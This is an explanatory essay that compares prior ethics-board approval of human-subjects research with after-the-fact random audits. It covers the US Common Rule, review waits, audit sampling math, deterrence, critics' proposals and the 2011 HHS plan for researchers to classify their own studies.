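# Auditing research after the fact instead of approving it in advance

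## How prior approval and after-the-fact audits work

Prior approval requires researchers to get permission before they begin a study. Most research on human subjects in the United States follows this rule. An ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB), usually at the researcher's university or hospital, must approve the study plan before the first volunteer takes part. The main alternative lets researchers start at once if they file a notice and keep records. It relies on after-the-fact audits, which check whether work already begun or finished followed the rules. Income tax works similarly. People declare their own earnings, the tax authority checks a small share of the returns, and those it catches cheating pay a penalty. The choice between the two methods has long divided medicine and the social sciences. AI laboratories now face it too, and some of their experiments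 could do harm that a penalty can't repair.

### What a review board does

*Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013), a report by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), traces the US system to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study and a 1963 experiment in Brooklyn, in which researchers injected live cancer cells into poor, elderly patients without their consent. Federal regulations followed in 1974. In 1979 a national commission published the Belmont Report, which set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 14 other departments and agencies adopted a shared text, the Common Rule, which they revised in 2017.

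The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, but most institutions send all their non-exempt human research to an IRB, whoever pays for it. According to the AAUP, institutions do this because they fear lawsuits from research subjects and do not want to risk their federal money.

*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a board to have at least five members. One must work mainly in science, one mainly outside it, and one must have no tie to the institution. Before approving a study, the board must find that the design keeps risks to subjects as low as it can, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It also checks that the choice of subjects is fair, that they will give informed consent, and that the researcher will protect their data. The board can approve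 a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can later suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve a study without the board's approval.

Under the rule, boards are supposed to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An IRB therefore weighs the danger to participants but has no mandate to consider how the findings might later affect everyone else.

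It is unclear how well prior approval protects people. The US Government Accountability Office's report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two federal agencies overseeing IRBs had never assessed how effective IRB reviews are, partly because there is no validated way to measure effectiveness. An audit system meant to match the protection of prior approval would therefore have no agreed benchmark.

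### The three levels of review, and the wait at each

The level of review depends mainly on whether a study poses more than minimal risk, meaning more than the risk of daily life or of a routine medical or psychological examination. The waits in the table are 2021 medians at academic organisations accredited by the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP, 2022).

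| Level | Typical study | Who decides | Median days from complete submission to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Anonymous survey, taste test, comparison of teaching methods | The institution chooses; usually someone other than the researcher | 12 |
| Expedited | Minimal-risk study of a type on a federal list | The chair or one or more experienced members | 22 |
| Full board | Most studies above minimal risk, and many below it | A majority of members present at a meeting | 43.5 |

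Exempt research falls into one of eight categories that the Common Rule frees from full IRB review. One category covers brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults, such as having them solve puzzles under different levels of noise. Some exempt studies that record identifiable information still need a limited review, in which the board looks only at privacy safeguards.

For the rest, federal law does not specify who must confirm that a study is exempt. HHS guidance on the pre-2018 rule recommends that researchers not make the decision alone, because they have a conflict of interest. But it accepts a system in which the researcher answers a yes-or-no checklist, files it and starts work immediately, so long as the answers lead to correct classifications. When the government revised the rule in 2017, it dropped a proposal to prescribe how institutions make these decisions (Federal Register,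 2017). The 12-day wait is therefore largely the institutions' own choice. Scholarly associations have complained to HHS that, as the AAUP summarises it, a researcher needs approval to be exempt from approval.

Expedited review is faster because the board doesn't have to meet. The reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. Since the 2017 revision, studies at this level no longer need periodic re-approval unless the board requires it.

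The full board can approve a study only at a meeting where more than half its members are present, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present vote for it. The board must then review the study again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. At the median AAHRPP organisation, a complete submission reached its first full-board review in 14 days, so most of the 43.5 days came afterwards, presumably while researchers answered the board's questions and rewrote their plans. For federally funded, non-exempt research, the institution must certify the board's approval to the funding agency before work begins.

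Waits vary more than medians across many organisations show. At UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, the monthly median for full-board studies ranged from 38 to 85 days between December 2023 and December 2024, and for exempt studies from 9 to 25. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* gives a median of 62 days for expedited studies and 59 for full-board ones. Expedited review is supposed to be the quicker route, so a researcher planning a survey cannot safely assume that low risk means a short wait.

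### The four parts of an after-the-fact regime

A system that lets people start first and checks them later needs registration, record-keeping, a way of selecting projects for audit, and sanctions, each of which depends on the others.

Registration means filing a short notice that a project exists, without waiting for permission. HHS's *Human Subjects Research Protections* (2011), a notice inviting comment on possible changes to the Common Rule, outlined a form of about one page naming the lead researcher and the purpose of the study; the researcher could begin after filing it. Auditors choose projects from the register, so even frequent audits would miss a project that was never registered, and the projects most worth checking may be the ones whose owners prefer not to file. A regime therefore needs another way to find unregistered work, such as matching published papers against the register,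 and must treat failure to register as an offence in its own right.

An auditor can learn from the register that a study happened, but can learn how it was done only from records. Under the Common Rule, institutions must keep a study's paperwork, including the proposal, the consent forms and any reports of injuries, for at least three years after it ends. An auditor who arrives in the fourth year may find that the records are gone. The person under audit also usually writes the records. A rule-breaker will lose them if the penalty for doing so is lighter than the penalty for the violation they would reveal, so missing records have to be punished about as heavily as the violation they might hide.

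Budgets and reorganisations can weaken selection more easily than the other parts of an audit. The University of Iowa's *2023 Compliance Program Annual Report* (2024) lists 43 checks of exempt studies in 2019 and none in the next four years. The university had redesigned its application for exempt studies and paused the checks while researchers got used to the new process. The rules for exempt research still applied, but this programme would not have caught a researcher who misclassified a study. Selection also fails if researchers can predict it, since they can then tidy up the projects due for a visit and neglect the rest.

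An audit without sanctions can still lead honest researchers to correct their mistakes, but it gives dishonest ones no reason to change. HHS enforces the Common Rule through its Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). The measures in the office's 2024 procedures range from corrective plans to restrictions that can halt all of an institution's HHS-funded research on human subjects. The office can also recommend debarment, which cuts an institution or researcher off from funding across the federal government. The heavier measures all depend on federal funding, so they have little effect on an organisation that receives none.

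### What a sample of audits can find

Suppose that a share f of all projects violates the rules and that auditors pick n projects at random. Each pick lands on a compliant project with probability 1 − f. If the picks are independent, the chance that all n are compliant is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is whatever remains:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

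The formula assumes that auditors detect every violation in the projects they examine, and that they examine only a small share of all projects. The table applies the formula to a common violation, which occurs in 10% of projects, and a rare one, which occurs in 0.1%.

| Random audits (n) | f = 10% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 19 | 86% | 1.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 63% |
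| Audits needed for a 95% chance | 29 | 2,995 |

The row for 19 audits matches AAHRPP's median academic organisation, which reported 1,721 active studies and 19 random internal audits of researchers in a year. If each audit covered one study, the audit rate was about 1.1%. Nineteen audits are enough to reveal a widespread problem, such as a consent form that one researcher in ten fills in wrongly, but would almost certainly miss a failing confined to one or two studies.

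Audits can find one violation and still miss most of the others. With f at 10%, the median organisation would have about 172 violating studies, and 19 audits would find roughly two of them. Any single violating study has the same 1.1% chance of being picked whether the failing is common or rare, but auditors learn more from finding a common one. Two badly completed forms in a sample of 19 point to a general fault, which the institution can fix for everybody by rewriting the form. Auditors would discover a single reckless experiment among 1,721 studies only if they picked that study.

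If 19 random audits find nothing, the institution can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 15% of its projects break the rules. Real audits also miss some violations. If an audit recognises a violation with probability d, then f × d replaces f in the formula. At d = 80%, the chance of catching the common failing with 19 audits drops from 86% to 79%.

### When the threat of an audit deters

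Sampling can still protect subjects if the prospect of an audit keeps researchers within the rules. The standard economic model of deterrence compares what someone gains by breaking a rule with what they can expect to lose. Let G be the gain, S the penalty, and p the chance of being caught. A person who weighs only these amounts will comply when

p × S > G, or equivalently S > G / p

If 5% of studies are audited and audits find a violation 80% of the time, the chance of catching a violation, p, is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so the penalty must exceed 25 times the gain. For a researcher who saves the equivalent of $10,000 by passing off a risky study as exempt, the penalty must exceed $250,000. At the median AAHRPP organisation's audit rate of 1.1%, with equally effective audits, the multiple rises to about 113.

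A smaller penalty can deter violations in long projects because audits have more chances to detect them. If each year brings a separate 4% chance of detection, a violation that stays visible for three years carries a total risk of about 11.5%, and the necessary penalty falls to roughly nine times the gain. Short projects lack this advantage, and an experiment that runs for an afternoon may be over before anyone draws the audit sample.

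This condition has two limits. First, penalties have a ceiling, because people can lose no more than their careers and assets, and a company no more than it is worth. When the gain from breaking a rule is large enough, only more audits or better ones can deter violations. Second, the condition applies only to people who know they are breaking a rule, so the threat of a penalty won't deter a researcher who sincerely believes a study is exempt. In its guidance on exemptions, HHS names researchers' lack of detailed knowledge of the regulations as a problem alongside their conflicts of interest, and a heavier fine does little about that lack of knowledge.

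### Random and for-cause audits

Random audits select from all registered projects by chance, while for-cause audits begin with a complaint, an incident or some other warning sign. For-cause audits waste less effort, since most random audits examine people who have done nothing wrong, but they depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) lists subjects and their families, study staff, institutional officials and published papers among its sources. A breach of confidentiality that no subject hears about is unlikely to reach the office through any of these. For-cause audits also can't show how common violations are, because they only examine projects already under suspicion.

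At AAHRPP's academic organisations, most internal audits of researchers are random, with 5,844 random audits against 387 for cause. OHRP also carries out "not-for-cause" evaluations, but it chooses institutions by factors such as research volume, past incidents and location rather than at random. This can send scarce inspectors where problems are more likely, but it leaves some institutions fairly sure that they won't be inspected. Even without such targeting, inspections are rare enough that institutions could be fairly sure of this. GAO counted about 2,300 US boards and reported that OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, inspecting every board once would take 575 years. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees IRBs that review trials of drugs and medical devices, averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021.

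### Audits that add to approval and audits that replace it

Nearly all the audits in these figures are of studies that a board had already approved, so the auditor can compare what the researcher did with the approved plan. When audits replace approval, there is no approved plan. The researcher alone has decided which risk category the project belongs in (self-classification), and the auditor may be the first outsider to check that decision.

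Audits at the same rate also miss far more violations when they replace prior approval than when they follow it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 proposals would break the rules as first drafted, and review corrects 80 of them. Audits with a 4% chance of detecting each violation then catch about one of the remaining 20. Without review, the same audits catch four of the 100 and miss 96. At any low audit rate, audits that replace approval can match it only if the threat of punishment prevents most of the violations that review would have faced. Critics who want to end prior approval for low-risk research also argue that most of what boards correct there was never dangerous.

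## Critics of ethics boards and what they would put in their place

Critics of ethics boards agree far more about the faults than about the remedy. Some would let researchers start without permission and rely on lawsuits or professional discipline when something goes wrong. Others would keep the boards but make them faster or give them less to review. The most direct case for audits is *To Protect Human Subjects, Review What Was Done, Not Proposed* (2012), a short article in *Science* by the Columbia University psychiatrists Klitzman and Appelbaum.

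### The case for auditing

Klitzman and Appelbaum were responding to a 2011 federal proposal that would have let some minimal-risk studies start without review. They argue that because a board has only a plan to review before a study starts, its members focus mostly on the wording of the plan and the consent form, and researchers learn to polish their applications. Volunteers gain little from this. Earlier studies had found gaps in subjects' understanding of the research they had joined, yet once a board has approved a study, the researcher generally has no duty to check whether the consent process is working.

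Judging a plan also means guessing whether a question will upset people or whether they will understand a phrase, and boards often disagree about the same study. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, a review of a book by the law professor Carl Schneider, mentions a study in which one board thought it too dangerous to give subjects vitamin A and another thought it too dangerous to withhold it. Boards' standards may also drift. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, describe an experiment in which Levari and colleagues gave mock ethics boards invented proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell, members kept flagging the same percentage, apparently by widening their idea of what was unethical. Auditors might well do the same. Klitzman and Appelbaum concede that such problems could arise under any system, and claim only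 that speculation makes them worse.

Under the proposal, auditors would use validated questionnaires after a study to measure how well subjects had understood it and whether its procedures had distressed them. Researchers who expected auditors to judge them on the answers would have a reason to look for better ways of explaining their work, and others could copy the methods that scored well.

There may be a lot to gain from simpler consent rules. Astral Codex Ten's review of a book by the physician and lawyer Simon Whitney describes an experiment in which Lasagna and Epstein gave patients one of three consent forms for a hypothetical procedure. Those who read a short form listing only the major risks scored twice as high on a comprehension test as those who read a longer one. They were also less likely to overlook something in their medical history that made the procedure dangerous for them.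 Boards had been pushing for longer forms. In ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments, Harvard's board required a four-page form, which patients had to sign during a heart attack. Relative to population, the American arm recruited patients a hundred times more slowly than the British arm, where regulators let doctors use their common sense about consent.

A board could measure understanding without giving up prior approval, though, by approving a study first and sending out the questionnaires afterwards. Klitzman and Appelbaum reply that adding audits to the present system would leave its labour and delay in place, and that every further layer of review costs money. That is a separate claim, and it depends on how much harm boards prevent in low-risk studies, which nobody has measured. In a later interview, IRB Advisor's *The Ethics Police*, Klitzman acknowledged that complete data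 did not exist on whether boards deter unethical research. His own sense was that review had sometimes hindered science without protecting people any better.

Klitzman and Appelbaum cite as models tax audits, audits of the government health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, hospital accreditation, the committees that monitor patient safety during clinical trials, and lawsuits for injury. In each case somebody examines only a small share of the activity, at random or for cause. They admit that none is exactly comparable to research oversight. The comparison with safety committees seems especially weak, because those committees monitor ongoing trials that an ethics board has already approved.

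Under the proposal, a researcher who fails an audit would face only closer monitoring and perhaps prior review of later studies, which is already the rule for nearly everyone. By the deterrence condition, that might do little to stop a cynic. Suppose that wrongly filing a study as minimal-risk saves one review, and that the chance of detection is 4%. A researcher who cared only about avoiding reviews would break the rule unless getting caught meant more than 25 extra reviews, or roughly ten years of them for someone who runs two or three studies a year. Leniency makes sense when boards themselves disagree about what counts as minimal risk, since an auditor who disagrees with a researcher hasn't necessarily caught an error. But the article names no heavier penalty for researchers who misclassify studies on purpose.

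Klitzman and Appelbaum would also let researchers appeal a board's decision, and suggest that OHRP could set up regional boards to hear the appeals. At present, a researcher who objects can usually complain only to the board that made the decision. The argument is that appeals would be easier to decide under an audit system, because the regional boards would have evidence of what happened instead of competing fears about what might happen.

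They say prior review may be desirable for studies with substantial risks and uncertain benefits. They would start by auditing minimal-risk work and, if that went well, extend audits step by step to riskier studies, but they don't say how to judge success or where the extension should stop.

### Critics who rely on lawsuits or discipline

Schneider, who teaches law and medicine at the University of Michigan, would abolish the boards. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed about his book *The Censor's Hand* (2015), he argues that boards have an incentive to refuse studies, because they may be blamed for whatever follows an approval but suffer little for a refusal. He says that dealing with boards can consume 15% of the budget of a study at several sites. He would treat researchers as the law treats doctors and journalists, who need no board's permission for each treatment or interview question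 but face administrative penalties, prosecution or lawsuits if they do wrong. If existing sanctions are too weak, he says, the government can add harsher ones.

The comparison with doctors leaves out that states license doctors before they may practise, and that regulators approve most drugs before anyone may sell them. A doctor also chooses a treatment for the patient's benefit, whereas a research subject often takes a risk for the benefit of others.

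Hamburger (2004), in *The New Censorship*, argues for a similar remedy on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment generally forbids the government to license speech or the press, and much research consists of asking people questions and publishing the answers. In his view, a rule that makes scholars get permission first is a licensing system, even though the government imposes it through conditions on funding. He would let injured subjects sue for negligence and hold physicians who study their own patients to a stricter duty of care. The government could still weigh risks when it awards grants or controls access to places such as prisons, and could perhaps license some especially harmful physical procedures, provided it did not single out researchers.

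Hamburger thinks the danger is too small to justify more. He cites a 1970s survey of 2,384 research projects, 3% of which had harmed a total of 158 subjects, mostly in trivial or temporary ways. But many of those projects would have gone through some form of review, so the survey can't show what would happen without it. Hamburger himself points out that nobody ran a controlled comparison while it was still possible.

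Liability also leaves gaps that an audit could fill. Hamburger notes that courts do not ordinarily award damages for distress caused by negligence. He considers such harms too trivial or subjective for the law, but they are among the more likely harms of social research, and under his system they would usually carry no penalty. Subjects also cannot sue over an injury they do not know about. Pacific Standard's reviewer objects more bluntly to Schneider's plan, saying that a lawsuit after the injury comes too late to offer much protection.

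The AAUP would rely on professional discipline. It would exempt research on autonomous adults if the method imposes no more than minimal risk or consists entirely of speech or writing freely exchanged between researcher and subject. The researcher alone would decide whether a study qualifies. Departments would keep records of the work and its effects on subjects, and could appoint an adviser for novices and anyone in doubt. A researcher who misclassified a study, knowingly or through inexcusable ignorance, could face a misconduct charge.

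The association argues that disagreements will mostly concern borderline cases, where a board has no better evidence than the researcher. It adds that when HHS advised institutions in 1995 not to let researchers exempt themselves, it presented no finding that researchers had been making these decisions badly. Both points have force, but a case being borderline isn't in itself a reason to give the benefit of the doubt to the researcher, who has an interest in the outcome. A misconduct charge also usually depends on somebody noticing a problem. The departmental records would be more useful if an auditor read a sample of them.

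### Critics who would keep the boards

Whitney once sat on Stanford's ethics board and wants boards to work as they did before 1998. According to Astral Codex Ten, he would allow brief or spoken consent for research without risk, drop trivial warnings from consent forms, let institutions run their own boards with little federal interference, and let researchers appeal to a dean or chancellor. The reviewer, Scott Alexander, doubts that a dean would dare to overrule the experts.

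Whitney's main evidence is the harm caused by delay. He finds five unexpected deaths from research in 25 years, compared with about 6,000 deaths that he attributes to a six-month delay in the ISIS-2 trial alone. The second figure is right only if hospitals would have adopted the treatment six months sooner had the trial finished sooner, which is plausible but hard to prove. Even if the figure is right, a consent form caused the delay, and Whitney's own reforms would shorten the form but keep the board.

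Morris and colleagues, including the psychiatrist Sally Satel, propose ten principles called the Mudd Code, after the auditorium where they first presented them. Boards would finish each review in about three weeks, open recordings of their deliberations to the public, name their reviewers and publish yearly statistics on their performance. They would have to justify every demand by one of the three principles of the Belmont Report, and a "science advocate" would attend every meeting to speak for the value of the research. The code provides for checking boards after the fact but not for auditing researchers. One principle places minimal-risk work outside the boards' mandate but entitles it to expedited review, which is still prior approval.

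Other reformers also want to change the boards themselves. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants federally funded researchers to be free to choose among accredited boards, so that slow ones lose business. It cites a trial of influenza vaccines in which hospitals that accepted an outside board's decision got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 for those that didn't. The historian Zachary Schrag would exempt social science from board review entirely, a proposal that Marginal Revolution's *Institutional Review Boards Should be Curtailed* (2022) endorses. In The New Rambler's *Research Censorship on Campus* (2015), another review of Schneider's book, the health lawyer George Annas also proposes exempting surveys and interviews of adults, but he wants a national board to review extreme and unusual research.

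| Critic | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Klitzman and Appelbaum | Registration for minimal-risk work; perhaps prior review for substantial risk | Audits of a sample, then closer monitoring or prior review of later studies |
| Schneider | No board approval | Administrative penalties, prosecution, lawsuits |
| Hamburger | Risk check by funders; perhaps licences for some dangerous physical procedures | Lawsuits for negligence |
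| AAUP | Researcher decides whether low-risk or speech-only work is exempt | Misconduct charges |
| Whitney | Local boards with lighter consent rules | Federal action only where an institution fails badly |
| Morris and colleagues | Faster, more open boards with a narrower remit | Published statistics on the boards |

### Whether somebody else must decide first

In *In defence of governance*, Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan (2017) base their philosophical defence of prior review on the value of enquiry rather than the dangers of research. They accept that social research often carries little risk, and they conclude that protecting participants can't by itself justify reviewing all of it. They argue that people cannot live a fully human life without asking questions about themselves and the world. Research is the organised form of this activity, and a society should care whether its members flourish,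 so society has a stake in what researchers do.

Sheehan and colleagues acknowledge that society's stake in research doesn't settle how society should exercise it. Reasonable people can disagree about which studies should go ahead. For example, a researcher may assert a right to proceed, a funder may see no social benefit, and an outsider may think the risks too high. Sheehan and colleagues argue that since no answer will satisfy everyone, legitimacy has to come from a fair procedure, and the decision has to come before the study. They borrow four conditions for this procedure from a model for rationing health care. The decision-makers must publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, allow appeals and revisions, and work under some form of regulation that enforces the other three conditions.

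Hammersley, in *Response to Sheehan et al's 'In defence of governance'*, uses ethical disagreement as an argument against Sheehan et al. Critics had already cited such disagreement to question whether boards have any special ethical expertise. Board members may also know little about a study's setting or methods. Hammersley points out that society could respond to disagreement by letting researchers make the best decision they can, subject to later review if someone complains, or by giving the decision to a committee that has authority but arguably lacks expertise. He says that his opponents never explain why the committee is better. Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan (2018), in *Reasonable disagreement and the justification of pre-emptive ethics governance in social research*, replied that the core dispute was over the justification for their model of governance.

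Hammersley is right that when the decision is made doesn't determine who should make it. Someone always decides to go ahead before a study begins, even if it is only the researcher. The better argument for having an outsider decide is that researchers gain from a study while other people bear its risks, so researchers are badly placed to judge whether their own work is exceptional. Pacific Standard's reviewer makes much the same point by asking whether boards or researchers should decide what is exceptional.

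Many existing boards also fall short of the four conditions. US rules permit institutions to offer an appeal but don't require it, and the Mudd Code's call for open deliberations suggests that boards don't already hold them. Sheehan and colleagues also pose a wider question than US boards may answer, since those boards are not supposed to weigh long-range effects. Giving a committee the power to decide which research is worth doing is close to what Hamburger calls censorship.

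The two sides' proposals are closer than their principles suggest. For a type of study that keeps raising the same concerns, Sheehan and colleagues would replace full review with a regularly audited template. Someone would first check that a project qualified for the template. Klitzman and Appelbaum would leave that check to the researcher and inspect a sample later.

### Whether research resembles tax

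According to Klitzman and Appelbaum's article, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reviewed 1.1% of more than 140 million individual returns in fiscal year 2011 and recouped more than $55 billion, while its enforcement work cost about $5.5 billion. Audits also encourage people whom the IRS never audits to pay. The median accredited academic organisation already audits about the same share of its studies at random as the IRS does of tax returns, so the rate itself is realistic for research.

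Tax violations and research violations differ in who bears the loss and whether it can be repaired. A taxpayer who underpaid pays the rest with interest and perhaps a penalty, which can leave the treasury no worse off. The treasury can also absorb the losses it never discovers, because they are spread over millions of returns. But if a careless researcher lets an employer learn of someone's psychiatric diagnosis, that person bears the whole loss, however well other researchers follow the rules, and no fine makes the diagnosis secret again.

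The tax authority also audits on behalf of the government, which loses money when people underpay. Under the 2011 plan, by contrast, a university's own ethics board would do the auditing, and the university shares the researcher's interest in avoiding a scandal. The IRS can also check a tax return against what employers and banks report paying the taxpayer. Questionnaires to subjects would similarly provide evidence that the researcher didn't write, which makes them more useful than an inspection of the researcher's files.

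These differences matter least for the studies that Klitzman and Appelbaum would excuse first. An anonymous survey about shopping is likely to cause boredom or annoyance at worst, which an apology puts right. The differences matter a great deal for riskier work, but prior approval has failed there too. In 2004 Dan Markingson, a 26-year-old with a psychotic illness, died in a trial of antipsychotic drugs that a board had reviewed. According to Pacific Standard, the researchers had enrolled him although he was unable to consent, and nobody acted on concerns that he was getting worse. The reviewer concludes that the trial needed more and better board involvement. As Klitzman and Appelbaum would predict, the failures lay in what people did during the trial, but an audit afterwards could not have prevented his death.

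Several kinds of oversight failed to stop the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated from the early 1930s to 1972. An ethics committee had apparently reviewed it, as Hamburger notes. Peter Buxtun, who learned of the study as a social worker, complained for six years, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the responsible board heard his complaint and found no problem. Lawsuits were unlikely to help while the men believed they were receiving free treatment. An auditor who interviewed them might have exposed the deception. But a study with a 1.1% chance of an audit each year has only about a 36% chance of being audited at all in 40 years, and an auditor of the time might have been as indifferent as the board.

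### When penalties make institutions cautious

After-the-fact enforcement helped create the boards that these critics complain about. The Institute for Progress reports that HHS suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002. Inspectors looked largely at procedure, such as whether boards had documented every step of a review. Universities responded by hiring compliance staff. Astral Codex Ten reports that the staff of Northwestern University's board grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 by 2007.

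Audits of researchers could have the same effect if auditors focused on paperwork and the penalties fell on the whole institution. To avoid penalties, a university might bring back internal approval on its own. Lawsuits create similar pressure. Hamburger expected universities to keep their boards even if courts struck down the federal rules, because boards help limit liability for negligence. Measuring what subjects understood and felt would give universities less reason to perfect their paperwork, but only if the penalties depended on those measurements.

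Researchers may also miss the protection that approval gives them. Lee Jussim, a Rutgers University psychologist who co-wrote the Mudd Code, and a collaborator went through three investigations over six months after somebody complained about "biased" questions in their research on academics' political views. According to Morris and colleagues, the two had to produce extensive documentation to prove that they had followed the plan the board had approved. Under an audit system, they would have had no approved plan to cite and would have had to defend the questions on their merits.

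## The 2011 US plan for random audits, and researchers who classify their own studies

In July 2011 the US government considered letting researchers decide whether a low-risk study needed board review, and auditing a random sample of their decisions afterwards. HHS described the plan in an advance notice, which US agencies use early in rule-making to ask for comments on changes they are considering. Klitzman and Appelbaum supported the plan the next year, but it never became law. The government's formal proposal in 2015 left out the random audits, and the final rule of 2017 let institutions handle exempt studies much as before.

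### Exempt studies that still needed permission

The plan was meant to make an older reform work. When HHS created broad exemptions for educational, behavioural and social research in 1981, it expected boards to have much less work and researchers less paperwork. But it also let institutions choose their own procedures for exempt studies. Most had their boards decide which studies were exempt, according to the National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. The committee found that, in practice, all research involving people came under the boards from the start.

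In 2011 HHS wanted to stop institutions from making researchers wait for someone to confirm that their studies were exempt. It wrote that the delay "appears to slow research without adding significant protection to subjects".

### What researchers could have started at once

HHS proposed to keep the six existing exemptions, widen them, and rename the category "excused". The biggest change concerned surveys and interviews. Under the old rule, a survey lost its exemption if the researcher recorded who had given which answers and a leak could expose those people to prosecution or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. HHS proposed to remove that limit for adults able to give legally valid consent. A researcher could have started interviewing people about their drug use, and recording their names, on the day they submitted the form.

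The category would also have included some harmless experiments, such as showing people a video and then testing their word associations. A third group covered research on data or biological samples collected for another purpose, even if the researcher kept the names. Some of these studies would still have needed consent.

HHS thought it could safely excuse so much research from board review because it planned to make every researcher follow data security standards, modelled partly on the rules for medical records. It sorted the risks of research into physical, psychological and informational ones. Informational harm happens when facts about a person reach the wrong people. HHS attributed most leaks of health information from researchers to poor data security, and doubted that board members had the right expertise to prevent them. Excused studies would skip board review but still be subject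 to the regulations, so HHS wanted to drop the word "exempt" and asked whether "registered" would be a better name.

Security standards do not prevent psychological harm. SACHRP (2011), the committee that advises the head of HHS on research protections, gave the example of a study that interviews grieving relatives within days of a death. The committee wrote that such a study may well deserve approval, but that it needs safeguards that would be lost if nobody reviewed it and its risks were treated as merely informational. HHS had already asked whether surveys on emotionally charged topics, such as sexual abuse, should qualify, and who should decide which topics count as emotionally charged.

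### An audit of the form

Institutions could still have looked at some registration forms on arrival and sent a study to expedited review or, in exceptionally rare cases, to the full board. HHS expected them to do this for a relatively small percentage of forms, and meant to discourage them from reviewing every form in depth, whether before or after a study began.

They would also have had to audit a random sample of excused studies. In most cases the audit would have been "a brief review of the registration form", which HHS compared to the check that many institutions already made before confirming an exemption. The main differences would have been that the audit came later and covered only a small share of studies.

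Such an audit can show whether a study belonged in the excused category if the researcher described it correctly. It would catch a survey of schoolchildren filed under a heading for adults, but it would probably miss a researcher who promised anonymity on the form and then stored the names, because the auditor would see only the form. Klitzman and Appelbaum wanted auditors to ask subjects what they had understood and whether the study had distressed them, but the HHS plan did not require this.

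Rereading forms would also be a weak deterrent. If an institution audits 5% of its excused studies and half of all misclassifications are visible on the form, the chance of catching a given misclassification is 2.5%. By the deterrence condition, the penalty would then have to exceed 40 times what the researcher gained.

But HHS wanted the audit to encourage institutions to use their new freedom, by letting them check whether researchers were classifying studies correctly without reviewing every study. A light audit suits that purpose fairly well. An institution that reads a few dozen forms and finds no errors has some reason to believe that its researchers understand the categories.

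HHS was openly unsure about the design, and three of the notice's 74 questions dealt with it directly:

- Question 19 asked whether researchers should wait briefly after filing, perhaps a week, so that institutions could look at the forms and pull out studies that did not qualify.
- Question 21 asked whether the government should require audits at all, whether it should set a minimum percentage, and whether auditors should choose studies by some method other than chance.
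- Question 22 asked whether audits after the fact protect subjects well enough compared with review beforehand. HHS also wanted to know whether the audits might prove more burdensome than the existing system, whether researchers had the objectivity and expertise to classify their own work, and whether a one-page form would tell auditors enough.

### Why universities objected

HHS received 1,051 comments on the notice, and researchers were the largest group of commenters. University associations liked the idea of less review for low-risk research, but they opposed the register and the audits.

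Carol Blum (2011) wrote *Response to HHS and OSTP on Human Subjects Research Protections* for the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of 188 research universities. She argued that review before a study starts protects subjects in a way that a later audit cannot, and that researchers may know the regulations less well than the staff who screen projects every day. COGR wanted neither registration nor required audits, so it considered a waiting period irrelevant.

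Parts of this reply are hard to reconcile. Blum also wrote that data from most social and educational studies would rarely cause harm even if leaked, and she asked HHS to extend the exemptions to deception studies, mild exercise and research on internet behaviour. If these studies are that safe, subjects lose little when nobody checks the classification first.

Her point about liability is stronger. HHS holds the institution responsible when somebody wrongly treats a study as exempt, so under the plan the university would have answered for decisions its researchers made. It would have had good reason to keep reading every form, even if HHS discouraged it. Blum also feared that the new requirements would limit some research or drive it underground, especially students' projects. Auditors could not check research that had gone underground.

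The Association of American Universities and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities sent a joint reply, *AAU-APLU Response to ANPRM on Human Subjects Protection* (2011). They wrote that retrospective audits "do not protect human subjects and create more problems than they solve". HHS had not explained what would happen when an audit found a problem, who would be accountable for it and for fixing it, or how often audits would take place. Universities would also have to keep track of studies that researchers had failed to submit. The associations expected this uncertainty to make universities more cautious, though HHS hoped to make them less so.

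They suggested that if some research poses too little risk to need review, the government should simply let institutions not review it, without building a parallel system of registration and audit. This would cost less than the HHS plan, but an institution would have no way to find out that its researchers had misunderstood the categories unless somebody complained.

The audits need not have been a heavy burden. A university that now reads applications for 1,000 exempt studies a year would have read 50 at an audit rate of 5%. But it would have saved the work of reading the other 950 only if it felt safe skipping them, and the notice did not make that safe.

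### Training, penalties and a one-week wait

SACHRP took a middle position. It agreed in principle with simplifying the review of low-risk studies, and listed what would have to change before researchers could classify their own:

- The regulations, which said almost nothing about researchers' duties, would have to make the researcher and not the institution directly responsible for the decision.
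- A panel of experts from several disciplines would have to rewrite the categories so that researchers could apply them correctly and consistently.
- Any wider categories would have to take account of the topic, the people studied and the setting as well as the method.
- Researchers would need continuing training in research ethics and specific training in making these decisions.

SACHRP opposed mandatory audits, partly because HHS had not said what standard auditors would apply. Researchers who do not know what an auditor will look for tend to document everything, and the committee feared that audits would create paperwork for studies that needed very little. It preferred to let each institution monitor classifications in its own way, as a form of education. It also thought that researchers who had acted reasonably and in good faith should face no sanctions, and that their institutions should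 not have to report them.

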